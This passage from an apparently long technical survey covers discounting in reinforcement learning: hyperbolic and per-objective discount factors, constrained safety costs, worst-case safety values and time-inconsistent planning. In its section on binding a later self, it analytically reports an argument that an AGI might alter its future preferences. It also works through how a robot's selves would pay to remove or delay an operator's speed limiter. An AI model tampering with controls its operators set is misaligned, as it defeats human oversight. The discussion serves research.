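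Suppose the robot returns to its depot every 20 steps. On each visit it can take a parcel worth 1 unit or wait one step for a parcel worth 1.1, and waiting doesn't delay its next visit. With k = 1, the best plan from the start is to take the smaller parcel on the first visit and wait on all later ones, since they are more than nine steps away. But the robot is in the same state on every visit, and with fixed critic weights it takes the smaller parcel each time. No stationary policy can follow the best plan, because the plan requires different actions in that state. Skalse and Abate prove that such cases exist even among problems that always end within a limited number of steps.

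Schultheis and colleagues had already raised this objection, writing that a static value function and policy cannot model preference reversals over time. If the state includes the delays, a stationary policy can still choose a reward of 1 now over 1.1 a step later, and make the opposite choice when both are delayed by 365 steps. But it cannot act differently in an identical state simply because time has passed. This problem could not appear in Pathworld, where the agent makes only one decision.

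### Keeping the clock running

The correction is to let values depend on the time since the start. The constant factor in the Bellman equation becomes the one-step factor for the current step:

Q_t(s, a) = E[ r + (d(t + 1)/d(t)) · max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′. In the gym example, the benefit is worth 30 when it arrives at step 2. The one-step factor at step 1 is 2/3, so exercising is worth −16 + (2/3) × 30 = 4. The factor at step 0 is 1/2, so buying the membership is worth −1 + (1/2) × 4 = 1. The plan had this same value at the start, and the agent now carries it out. This is precommitment, as with the time-augmented policies for the summed criterion.

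Schultheis and colleagues derived the equivalent equation for continuous time, in which the falling expected hazard rate replaces the constant discount rate. They applied it to a simulated saver who can spend income immediately or invest it to earn interest. The best policy is to spend at first, when the process may well end soon, and to invest once survival has made a low hazard more likely. With exponential discounting, the best action for a given account balance and interest rate never changes with time. Their method requires a known model of the environment, which a robot learning by trial and error usually lacks.

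Moghimi and colleagues, who also report better Atari scores from their corrected agent, keep the separate critics and change the weights. If critic i starts with weight wᵢ, its weight at step t is

wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼγⱼᵗ

These are the running weights that Pitis derived for separate objectives, scaled to add up to 1. In the example with ten critics, each starts with a weight of 10%. The critic with the largest discount factor, 0.95, has 65% of the weight after nine steps and 99.6% after 50, so from then on the agent discounts almost exactly as if 0.95 were its only factor. The objective with the largest factor comes to dominate in the same way under the summed criterion.

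For tasks that never end, Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the one-step discount factor. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, discounting is hyperbolic for the first 98 steps and exponential afterwards. The capped curve satisfies the main condition on discounting in Chen and Allen (2025), *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, which requires the discount weights counted from any step onwards to have a bounded sum. The plain hyperbola fails this condition because its weights have an infinite sum. The condition does allow individual one-step factors above 1. Under this condition and a few others, Chen and Allen prove that an optimal policy exists, with a separate rule for each time step, and show that a version of Q-learning can find it.

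### One curve for every reward

Hyperbolic discounting changes how the robot weighs near and distant rewards, but it still applies the same discount curve to speed and hardware. This is easy to miss because one curve can resemble both of the robot's discount factors. With k = 0.01, the one-step factor starts at 0.990, which the owner wants for speed, and reaches 0.999, which the owner wants for hardware, after about 900 steps. One curve might serve both reasonably well if speed rewards always came early and repairs always came late. In the original example, a fast step gains one unit but leads to a ten-unit repair 500 steps later. The repair is discounted to 10/6 ≈ 1.7 units, which is more than the gain, so the robot drives gently.

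The resemblance fails when the delays change. A parcel due in 900 steps gets the slow discounting meant for hardware, and a breakdown ten steps away gets the steep discounting meant for speed. In the fast-or-gentle example, both rewards arrive at the same step, so any shared discount function multiplies both by the same d(t). Fast driving is then worth twice as much as gentle driving at every step, whatever the shape of the curve, so a shared function can never produce the switch to gentle driving after 77 steps that was the best plan under separate factors.

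Separate discount factors do reduce to one curve when every objective pays the same reward, apart from a constant multiplier. If objective k pays cₖ times a common reward r, the summed criterion becomes

Σₖ Σₜ γₖᵗ · cₖ · r(t) = Σₜ ( Σₖ cₖγₖᵗ ) · r(t)

The sum in brackets depends only on t, so it acts as a single discount function. For example, if two co-owners share the robot's profits equally and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, together they discount with the average of the two exponential curves. A profit 500 steps away keeps 31% of its weight, whether it comes from a fast delivery or an avoided repair. If one owner cares only about deliveries and the other only about repairs, the common reward no longer factors out, and no single curve represents them both.

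Fedus and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and a 2015 proposal by Edwards, Littman and Isbell. That proposal splits the reward into components with separate discount factors, while the critics that Fedus and colleagues use all predict the same reward over different horizons. The critics that Samiei and colleagues trained also share one reward, but the weights on these critics vary with the state, so their weighted sum doesn't correspond to one fixed discount function.

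A designer can also give each objective its own hyperbolic discount function. Suppose the robot's speed rewards have k = 0.01 and its hardware rewards k = 0.001, in a long but finite task. In the fast-or-gentle example, gentle driving becomes the better choice after 125 steps, but the weight of hardware relative to speed never rises above ten. If a gentle step earned only 0.01 units, the robot would never switch to gentle driving, whereas with exponential factors of 0.99 and 0.999 it switched after 509 steps, giving up a reward a hundred times larger. Separate hyperbolas can therefore express greater patience about one objective without letting that objective eventually override all the others. The robot would still have to keep counting steps from the start of the task, because if it reset the count to 0 each time it replanned, it would drive fast throughout.

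## Turning long-horizon objectives into constraints

Giving each objective its own hyperbolic discount function stops the most slowly discounted objective from eventually overriding the rest. But this method still adds the objectives together, so a large enough gain in speed can always outweigh some harm. A designer can rule out that trade-off by instead having the agent maximise its task reward while keeping wear or harm below a limit.

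The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that penalties in the reward can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantee it. It adds that a single reward cannot cleanly express different kinds of limits. For a drone, the rule against collisions applies in every state, while a limit on communication delays may apply only statistically, over a window of time.

### Reward and cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a second signal, the cost c, alongside the reward. The designer sets a limit b, and the agent has to

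maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ γ_cᵗ · cₜ ] ≤ b

Here γ_c is the discount factor for the cost. Many definitions use the same factor for the reward and cost sums, but *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which plans the motion of self-driving cars, use a separate factor for the cost.

Algorithms often solve such problems in their *Lagrangian* form. Writing J_r and J_c for the two sums under a policy π, they look for

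min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − b)

The multiplier λ is the weight on each unit of cost. The designer chooses the cost limit instead of λ, and training finds λ. It improves the policy at the current λ, then raises λ if the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it if the cost is below the limit. For any fixed λ, the objective is again the summed criterion, so the best policy may still need to change over time.

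That difference makes the most patient objective less dominant. Under the summed criterion, the robot eventually gave up fast driving even when a gentle step earned only 0.01 units. If each fast step instead causes 0.01 units of wear, with a discount factor of 0.999 and a limit of 100 units on total discounted wear, driving fast forever uses only 10 units. The weight on the wear constraint then falls to zero, and the robot keeps driving fast. An operator can therefore give scratched paint a discount factor close to 1 without letting it dominate, provided the limit is loose enough.

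### How the robot spends its budget

Suppose a fast step adds 1 unit of speed, discounted at 0.99, and causes 0.5 units of wear, discounted at 0.999. Driving fast forever would cause 500 units of wear, five times the limit of 100. Early fast steps give the most speed per unit of wear because speed is discounted more steeply. The best plan is therefore to drive fast for 223 steps, which causes 99.99 units of wear. On the next step the robot drives fast with a probability of about 3%, which uses up the remainder on average, and after that it always drives gently. This plan achieves about 89 units of speed, compared with 20 for the best stationary policy, which drives fast 20% of the time.

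*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that this pattern holds generally. If some policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal policy that eventually becomes stationary. It may need to randomise before then, but this adds no more actions in total than there are constraints. The robot has one constraint and one added action, a final fast step taken with 3% probability.

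With a single discount factor, a randomised stationary policy is enough, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that this policy also needs at most one extra action per constraint. But it may have to randomise infinitely often. If speed also had a factor of 0.999, driving fast 20% of the time would be as good as spending the budget early, but the robot would have to choose its speed at random at every step.

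*Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for the robot's kind of problem, which has one discounted objective and a limit on a second objective with a different discount factor. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* simplifies the search by considering only stationary policies that never randomise. Under that restriction, the robot would have to drive gently at every step and earn no reward, because driving fast forever breaks the limit.

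In this example, a limit on wear also compensates for the weights that policy-gradient methods usually leave out. Without those weights, training favours fast driving until the penalty on wear passes 2, although the correct penalty for a stationary policy is 0.2. But training keeps raising the penalty while the measured wear exceeds 100, so the policy still ends up driving fast about 20% of the time. With a limit, the discount factor for wear also affects behaviour. At 0.99, driving fast forever would cause only 50 units of discounted wear, which is below the limit, so the robot would never slow down.

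### Failures too late to count

The choice of γ_c matters even more for rare, serious harm. Suppose a policy is certain to cause a collision at step 500, a collision has a cost of 1, and the limit on discounted cost is 0.01. With γ_c = 0.99, the discounted cost is 0.0066 and the policy passes, but with γ_c = 0.999 it is 0.61 and the policy fails.

A higher γ_c delays this blind spot but does not remove it. With a limit of 0.01, a policy that causes one collision satisfies the constraint if the collision comes at step 459 or later for γ_c = 0.99, and at step 4,603 or later for γ_c = 0.999. In a task that ends, the designer can set γ_c to 1. If the task can include at most one collision, the same limit then means a collision probability of at most 1%.

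Designers can also miss violations by measuring a cost and its limit on different scales. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) points out that the two scales must match, but many safety tasks state the limit as an undiscounted total for the episode. Suppose the operator allows 25 units of wear in 1,000 steps, and a policy causes 0.1 units per step. Its total is 100, four times the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is only about 10, so an algorithm that compares this figure with 25 accepts the policy.

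Costs over a long horizon are also hard to measure during training. Lim and Yoo study systems that run many simulations in parallel and update the policy after a short stretch of each. Often no episode finishes between two updates, so a complete episode's cost reflects several policies. They start groups of simulations at different points in the episode, so that the short stretches together cover all of it, and add up their costs. They keep this estimate below the limit by a margin that allows for sampling error and for the influence of earlier policies on the starting states. If the margin is large enough, the true cost stays within the limit with a probability the designer chooses.

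### Putting the remaining budget in the state

A limit on the average cost allows some runs to go far over it if others stay under. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the limit to every run instead. Their agent tracks its remaining budget z, which starts at b. After each step it subtracts the cost and divides by the safety discount factor:

z′ = (z − c)/γ_c

The budget z becomes part of the state. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, the agent receives a large penalty at every step instead. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can handle.

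Dividing by γ_c makes the unspent budget grow, like savings that earn interest. With a factor of 0.999, a budget of 100 grows by about 0.1 units per step, enough for one fast step in five. With 0.99, it grows by about 1 unit per step, twice what a fast step uses, so the robot can drive fast forever. At 0.999, the best plan is still to drive fast for 223 steps. The remaining budget is then too small for another fast step and would need about 3,400 gentle steps to grow enough. The robot can't take the 3% gamble, because a run in which it drove fast once more would exceed the limit.

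*Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) had already shown how to turn a decision problem with a limit on discounted losses in every run into an ordinary one. Sootla and colleagues proved that if the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite expected cost, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one. With finite penalties, the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows.

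In a pendulum swing-up task, the method kept every test run within the budget with each of three standard algorithms, while the Lagrangian versions of those algorithms exceeded it in some runs. In a harder navigation task, a few of the method's runs still exceeded the budget, and its average task performance was lower than the Lagrangian method's. In a double-pendulum task, removing z from the state made the agent overcautious, and it left much of its budget unused.

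These results support budget tracking, but they do not test a separate discount factor for safety, because Sootla and colleagues set that factor to 1 in every experiment with their own method. The results also do not show how to handle several limits at once or how to prevent violations during training.

### Worst-case safety values

Wear adds up, but a single serious collision may already be unacceptable. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the sum of costs with the worst moment of the run. The designer defines a safety margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in a collision. The safety value of a state is the best worst-case margin the agent can achieve from there:

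V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the agent's actions. If V(s) is zero or more, the agent can stay safe forever. Unfortunately, this equation is not a contraction, but adding a discount factor makes it one:

V(s) = (1 − γ_c) · g(s) + γ_c · min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret such a factor as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends now, only the current margin counts. The factor is only an aid to learning, and the designer moves it towards 1 during training to recover the worst-case value. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises adding discounting here as ad hoc.

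Stopping γ_c too far below 1 can be dangerous. Suppose the robot's safety margin is 1 until an unavoidable collision at step 500, when it drops to −1. The discounted safety value at the start is 1 − 2γ_c⁵⁰⁰. With γ_c = 0.99, this value is about 0.99, so the state looks almost perfectly safe. With γ_c = 0.999, it is about −0.21, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. The sign changes at γ_c ≈ 0.9986.

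Hsu and colleagues avoid this kind of error by also requiring the agent to reach a target. An episode that ends early then counts as a success only if the agent is already safely at the target. They proved that for any discount factor below 1, an exact calculation yields a set containing only states from which the agent can reach the target safely. Raising the factor can add states to this set but never removes any, and the set approaches the full set of such states as the factor approaches 1.

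This guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks. False successes, where the networks predicted success but the learned policy failed, occurred at rates of 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. Simulating the policy forward to check each prediction reduced the rate to zero for the cars, but this requires an accurate simulator.

Worst-case values suit collisions better than wear, since no single fast step wears out the robot. To use them for wear, the designer would have to include accumulated wear in the state and define the margin as how much more wear the robot can take before it breaks down.

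### A joint value for task and safety

The agent still has to combine its safety value with its task reward. One common approach is a safety filter, which overrides the task policy when it is about to do something unsafe. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a task policy that ignores safety keeps running into the filter, which makes the agent's behaviour jerky. They train one policy on a joint value:

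Q = (1 − γ) · min{ r, g } + γ · min{ r + E[V(s′)], Q_safe }

Q_safe is the worst-case safety value of the policy the agent is currently learning, and V(s′) is the joint value of the next state. When the margin and Q_safe are large, the equation reduces to the ordinary r + γE[V(s′)]. When an action leads to failure, Q_safe is negative and caps the action's value, however large the reward. Rao and colleagues update the safety value faster than the joint value so that it tracks the changing policy. They also multiply the safety margin by a large constant so that the cap doesn't limit the value of safe actions. For finite problems, they prove that, under certain conditions, the agent converges to the best task performance that a safe policy can achieve.

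Both values use the same discount factor, because γ again stands for the chance that the episode continues. Raising γ to give late failures more weight therefore also gives later task rewards more weight. If nothing else changes, the multiplier that guarantees the result also grows in proportion to (2 − γ)/(1 − γ). It is about ten times larger at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99, and Rao and colleagues warn that large multipliers can make training numerically unstable.

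The joint method was tested on 11 simulated movement tasks, with an adversary trying to make the agent fail and 1,500 evaluation runs per task. Its average cost per run never exceeded 0.03. One of the Lagrangian methods had an average cost of 153 on one task, though this varied greatly between training runs. The joint method earned more reward than a safety filter on ten tasks and the most reward of all five methods on six. On four of the other five tasks, the method with the highest reward also had more safety violations than the joint method. Eight of the tasks involve speed limits, which an agent breaks as soon as it moves too fast, so these results provide little evidence about harm that arrives hundreds of steps later.

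### Limits and changes of plan

A limit on discounted cost applies to the total measured from the first step. If the robot replans at every step and resets its budget to 100 each time, another fast step always fits within the budget. The robot then drives fast forever and causes 500 units of discounted wear. Carrying the remaining budget forward prevents this.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that limits on expected cost can make an agent change its plan even without discounting. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives an example in which an agent must spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half the time, chance takes it to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it chooses between an option that pays $10 per step and one that pays $20 but puts it in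 bad states 10% of the time. If the agent plans from the start, it has to reject the $20 option, because the average would be 15%. Once it reaches the choice, it can no longer end up in the other region and 10% is within the limit, so it prefers the $20 option.

Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal if the agent adjusts its limit along the way. When the agent reaches the choice, its remaining limit is 5%. But an event that could have happened and didn't then constrains what the agent can choose.

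The adjustment can also make a limit far too loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to keep the expected frequency of being broke to at most 30%. If the chance of winning a lottery is below 1/11, the best plan is to squander the winnings, since such a rare outcome hardly affects the average. By the same reasoning, a limit on the robot's expected collisions would permit reckless driving in any sufficiently rare situation.

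Applying the limit to every run, as *Sauté RL* does, removes this loophole but can leave the agent with no acceptable policy. This happens in the 12.5% example, where the unlucky region alone breaks the limit. Chong and colleagues conclude that limits should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect.

### Choosing the limit

Someone still has to choose the limit for each constraint. In the navigation tasks, Sootla and colleagues set it to the average cost of an agent trained without one, while Rao and colleagues set it to zero. These choices are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but an operator needs a limit that reflects which wear or injuries matter to the people concerned.

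Every limit that binds also implies a rate of exchange between the limited quantity and the reward. For the robot, allowing one more unit of wear adds about 0.27 units of speed when the limit is 100, and 0.77 when it is 50. An operator who knows how much speed a unit of wear is worth can check whether the implied rate is sensible, but could equally have put that value in the reward. With a limit of 500 or more, the robot ignores wear and drives fast forever. Limits are therefore more useful for injuries, which the operator may not accept at any rate of exchange. Even then, a limit of zero may leave the robot with no safe option except to stay parked.

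### Costs after deployment

An ordinary agent no longer needs its reward signal once it stops learning. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that an agent still needs it if its policy depends on the rewards received so far. In the paper's example, chance first gives an agent 4 units on one of two objectives, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. Its score is the lower of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward always scores 4, while one that can't observe it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

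An agent with a remaining budget must also observe each cost as it occurs so that it can subtract it. During training, engineers can fit a robot with instruments such as thermal cameras and accelerometers, or read hidden quantities from a simulator. These may be too expensive or unavailable on the street, and a sensor can fail. Worst-case safety values avoid the problem if the robot can observe the state they depend on. The running weights from the summed criterion also avoid it, since with constant discount factors they require only a clock.

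A learned model can estimate the missing signal, but Vamplew and Foale show that adding the model only at deployment may not help. In an extended version of their example, the model predicts the average first reward, 2 units on each objective, so the agent still cannot tell which objective is behind. An agent trained on the model's predictions from the start learns to take another route, which always gives 3 units on both. A delivery robot that will have to estimate its own wear during deliveries should likewise train with those estimates, even if the workshop can measure wear exactly.

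## Whether the agent's first plan should bind it later

An agent whose objectives have different discount factors comes to disagree with its own earlier plans. For example, the fast-or-gentle robot changes its ranking of how to drive at step 100. During the first 24 steps, when step 100 is at least 77 steps away, the summed criterion ranks driving gently at step 100 above driving fast. During the next 77 steps, up to and including step 100 itself, it ranks driving fast higher, even though the robot has learned nothing new. Economists describe this as a conflict between *selves*, where each self is the agent at one step, with its own ranking of everything that follows. The designer has to decide which self's ranking the agent should follow.

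### Binding, replanning and consistent planning

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, set out the main ways people handle a conflict between their earlier plans and their later preferences. People who don't notice the conflict keep revising their plans, and Strotz calls them spendthrifts. People who do notice can precommit, by removing later options or arranging a penalty for changing course, or they can use *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow.

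Strotz gives savings schemes with poor returns as an example of precommitment, and admits to taking an academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, which loses some interest. Strotz suggests that people don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they also pay to keep their options open.

The table applies these options to the robot. The last column gives each option's value to the robot at step 1,000, with discounting starting at that step.

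| Way of planning | Driving | Value at the first step | Value at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | fast for 77 steps, then gentle | 517 | 500 |
| Replanning | always fast | 100 | 100 |
| Consistent planning, ignoring the past | always fast | 100 | 100 |
| Consistent planning, reacting to past fast steps | always gentle | 500 | 500 |

Precommitment is best for the first self. It also leaves the later selves much better off than replanning does, even though each of them would prefer to restart the plan.

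### Later selves as other players

Consistent planning amounts to a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player, or self, that chooses only that step's action. The solution is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a policy under which no self can do better by choosing a different action, whatever has happened before, if all later selves follow the policy.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent's first self can take a reward of 4 at once, or take 1 and let the second self choose between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so it values the immediate 4 at 8 and the sequence 1, 1, 3 at 9. But the second self weights the last two steps 3 and 1, so it would take the immediate 3, a result the first self values at only 5. If the first self foresees this, it takes the 4.

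Foresight doesn't help the fast-or-gentle robot if its later selves choose based only on the current state. Its speed now doesn't affect their choices in that case, and a fast step earns a reward of 1 while a gentle one earns 0.5, so every self drives fast. Critics that evaluate the agent's shared policy lead to the same result. If their estimates converge, each action is the best one given what the agent will do later, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

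Foresight helps more when an action changes the choices that later selves face. The replanning robot never gets the service that loses five units of speed and saves 0.01 units of wear per step, because it always plans to get it 178 steps later. In one equilibrium, the robot gets the service at step 178, and if it missed that date it would get it 693 steps later, and so on. At step 178, getting the service immediately is worth 4.990 and waiting for the next date is worth 4.989, so the robot gets it. Between dates, waiting is always worth more than 4.990, so the robot waits. The first self gets the plan it wanted, but the equilibrium depends on a difference of less than 0.001.

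Gentle driving can also be an equilibrium if later selves respond to what earlier selves did. Suppose each self drives gently as long as all earlier selves have done so, but a single fast step makes every later self drive fast. A self then expects 500 from driving gently. If it drives fast, it gets 1 now and all later selves drive fast, which is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 in total, so it drives gently. The threat is credible in the sense the equilibrium requires because, if all later selves will drive fast, driving fast is worth 100 and driving gently only 99.5.

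The same threat can support the original plan, worth 517, if later selves ignore fast steps among the first 77. A policy needs only a clock and a record of whether any self has broken the rule, and a designer could add both to the state.

A permanent threat is risky for a robot that learns by trying random actions, because one accidental fast step would end gentle driving forever. A temporary threat is enough. If a fast step leads to 184 more fast steps before gentle driving resumes, the self that broke the rule gets 499.9 instead of 500. The selves that carry out the threat have no reason to cut it short, because each values the remaining fast steps and the gentle driving after them at slightly more than 500.

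No such threat works in a task with a known last step. The last self drives fast whatever happened before, so the self before it loses nothing by driving fast. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. In a task of 1,000 steps, the only equilibrium is to drive fast throughout, which is worth 100, while precommitment is worth about 333.

### Proving and computing equilibria

Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent's discount weights to change with its age. They prove that its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at each age are a constant multiple of the weights it originally gave the same dates. Running weights extend this rule to several objectives, using the same multiple for all of them. Small departures from the rule do little harm, because the loss, judged at the first step, is at most about the sum of the step-to-step changes in the weights. Rounding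 errors in a discount factor are therefore harmless, but the replanning robot departs from the rule by much more.

For agents that break the rule, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy exists under mild conditions. They call such a policy arguably rational for an agent that knows how its preferences will change. But there may be several equilibria with different values. In one of their examples, the agent that cares only about two steps and can collect a growing reward once has exactly two equilibria, to collect at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones. The first yields 1/2 immediately and the second yields 2/3 one step later. Lattimore and Hutter see the difficulty of choosing between equilibria as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

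Their proof shows that an equilibrium exists but not how to compute one. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for an agent that discounts exponentially at every step but whose discount factor changes over time, as when a person becomes more patient with age. If the factor approaches a limit at which there is essentially one best policy, all selves after some step T can use the same policy. The algorithm then works backwards from T, finding each earlier self's best action given what the later selves will do.

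Finding an equilibrium can be far harder than ordinary planning. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. That holds even if the discount factor changes only once, dropping to zero after step T. The problem is hard because T can be enormous even when it takes only a few digits to write, and the difficulty disappears when T is small. Gan and colleagues also give an algorithm for approximate equilibria, in which no self could gain more than a chosen small amount by changing its action.

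*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) turns the backward method into a learning algorithm for tasks with a fixed end. The algorithm starts with any policy and updates it from the last step to the first. At each step, it estimates the value of every action, assuming the agent will follow the updated policy at later steps, and changes the current action only if another is strictly better. With finitely many states and actions, the algorithm provably stops at an equilibrium after finitely many passes.

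Standard proofs of policy improvement don't apply here, because a change that helps one self can hurt another. Lesmana and Pun measure progress from the end of the task, where the last self's choice doesn't depend on any other self's. Their algorithm searches only policies based on the current state and time. The 1,000-step robot would therefore learn to drive fast throughout, which is the correct equilibrium but a poor outcome for every self except those near the end.

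### The first step as dictator

Precommitment lets the first step decide everything, and it is not obvious why it should. Pitis cites a result that dynamic consistency, together with some mild axioms, makes the first period's preferences decisive for all time. Pitis considers this a strong case against using dynamic consistency to settle long-term plans, because preferences change and people should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

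One reply is that the first self could follow a combined ranking that takes every later self into account. Pitis argues that this does not help much, because a finite group of early selves still decides the outcome if the future is endless, utilities are bounded and every self has some positive weight. For example, if each self had 0.1% less weight than the one before, the first 4,603 selves would have 99% of the total weight.

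Another way to treat all selves equally is to score each stationary policy by its average discounted value over the states the agent visits. In the work-and-play example, this method selects constant work, which is worth 3.00, even though playing once at the start would raise the first self's value to 3.20 without lowering any later self's value.

A better defence of precommitment may be that it leaves the later selves better off, even though they lose their say. In the robot example, every self after the switch gets 500 under the first self's plan, compared with 100 if all selves choose freely. This defence works when preferences differ only because each self starts discounting from its own step. It doesn't cover a change in what the owner wants. If a new city council took over the robot and cared more about speed, the old plan would impose the previous council's priorities.

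Strotz doubted that the question has a general answer, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" whose interests someone would have to compare. As a practical rule, he suggested that people can be trusted to bind themselves about the distant future, such as how to divide their savings between 1960 and 1970, but not when the commitment benefits them now but leaves them worse off later. By this rule, the robot could bind itself to drive gently from step 77 onwards, since its first self gains nothing immediately from how the robot drives then.

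Lesmana and Pun make two practical arguments against precommitment. First, standard dynamic programming cannot find the precommitted plan, because today's best plan doesn't stay best. This objection is weak for separate discount factors, because adding the time or the running weights to the state makes standard methods work again. Second, an agent acting for a person over a long period should be able to revise its plan as circumstances change. A precommitted policy can still respond to a blocked road or a flat battery, because it specifies an action for every state and time. But it cannot respond to new preferences unless the designer provides a way to change them.

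### Committing for a while

Pitis proposes two compromises that keep most of the value of the agent's first plan without binding the agent to it forever. In *N-step commitment*, the agent uses running weights as before but resets them to their starting values every N steps. If N is large, resetting loses little of the first plan's value, because that plan gives little weight to rewards after step N. In the work-and-play example, playing once and then working for 30 steps is already worth more than the best stationary policy, whatever the agent does afterwards.

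But each reset brings back the impatient behaviour. The work-and-play agent plays once every N steps, and the robot drives fast for the first 77 steps of every period. If N is 77 or less, the robot never drives gently. With N at 1,000, its driving is worth about 495 at the first step, slightly less than if it never drove fast. With N at 5,000, it is worth almost 517.

The second compromise, *historical discounting*, changes the weights gradually. After each step, the agent updates objective k's running weight by

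yₖ ← η · yₖ · γₖ/γ_Σ + (1 − η) · wₖ

Here γ_Σ is the overall discount factor, wₖ is the weight the current self would give the objective if it started over, and η ranges from 0 to 1. At η = 1 the rule gives ordinary running weights, and at η = 0 the agent replans at every step. For values in between, the influence of earlier selves fades but never fully disappears. If preferences stay the same and η is high enough, the work-and-play agent plays once and then works forever.

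Pitis also tested a version in which the agent's preference shifts gradually from constant play to occasional play over the first ten steps. The table gives the best behaviour for several settings and its value to the first self.

| η | Behaviour | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play for 5 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | play for 3 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.932 |
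| 0.9 | play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

Full commitment had to score highest in the last column, because that column uses only the first self's preferences. The result for the compromise is more useful. At η = 0.9 the first self loses only about 3% of its best value, and later selves can occasionally play, which they have come to prefer and which full commitment never allows.

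Which η is suitable depends on the problem. In the robot's running weights, speed falls by only 0.9% per step relative to hardware, and a small amount of blending can cancel that decline. If γ_Σ is 0.999, the robot drives fast forever unless η is above about 0.991. At η = 0.999, it switches to gentle driving after 81 steps, and the plan is still worth about 517.

The robot's behavior now also depends on γ_Σ. With η at 0.99, the robot never drives gently if γ_Σ is 0.999, but it switches to gentle driving after 118 steps if γ_Σ is 0.99. A designer who adopts historical discounting therefore has to justify a value for γ_Σ, or accept that an arbitrary setting determines how the robot drives.

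### Reasons to bind or change a later self

An agent that foresees a change in its preferences may try to prevent that change from taking effect. Strotz thought it rational for people to pay to do this, and Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent expecting to become short-sighted may benefit from doing the same. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy extend the argument to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argue that such a system could have time-inconsistent preferences without being irrational, and might try to modify its future self's preferences or restrict its decisions. In their view, this makes it harder to build a system that shares human values.

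The robot example shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose an engineer offers the robot a speed limiter that forces gentle driving from step 77 on. If its first self expects its later selves to drive fast forever, it would give up as much as 417 units for the limiter, because it values the outcome at 517 with the limiter and 100 without it.

Once the limiter is active, a self that correctly predicts the robot's behaviour would keep the limiter, which is worth 500 to it, because without it the robot would drive fast forever. A replanning self, which mispredicts its later behaviour, would expect 517 without the limiter and would give up as much as 17 units to remove it. Both selves would gain from delaying the limiter by another 77 steps, so an operator who relies on the limiter would also have to protect its timer.

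An agent that changes its mind may have no reason to bind itself to its first plan. *Myopia and Discounting* describes agents that have no real impatience but must estimate future rewards, with more error the further ahead they look. The paper shows that if these agents sensibly give less weight to noisier estimates, they can appear to discount hyperbolically and reverse their choices as rewards come closer. They have no wish to commit, because their later choices rest on better information. Similarly, if a designer set a robot's discount factor for hardware low only because distant wear is hard to predict, binding the robot to its first plan would commit it to its least accurate forecast.

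## Whether measured gains come from better preferences or easier learning

Agents that use several discount factors often score higher than agents that use one. The extra factors may let the agent act on preferences that a single factor can't express, or they may only make learning easier, and in most experiments it is unclear which explanation applies. The same ambiguity arises when a designer lowers a single discount factor, since the reason may be that wear far in the future is hard to predict rather than that anyone is impatient.

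Most of the evidence comes from tasks with one objective, such as scoring points in a video game. These tasks don't involve different time preferences for different kinds of reward, so even a large gain in score can't show that the agent represented such preferences.

### What a total score measures

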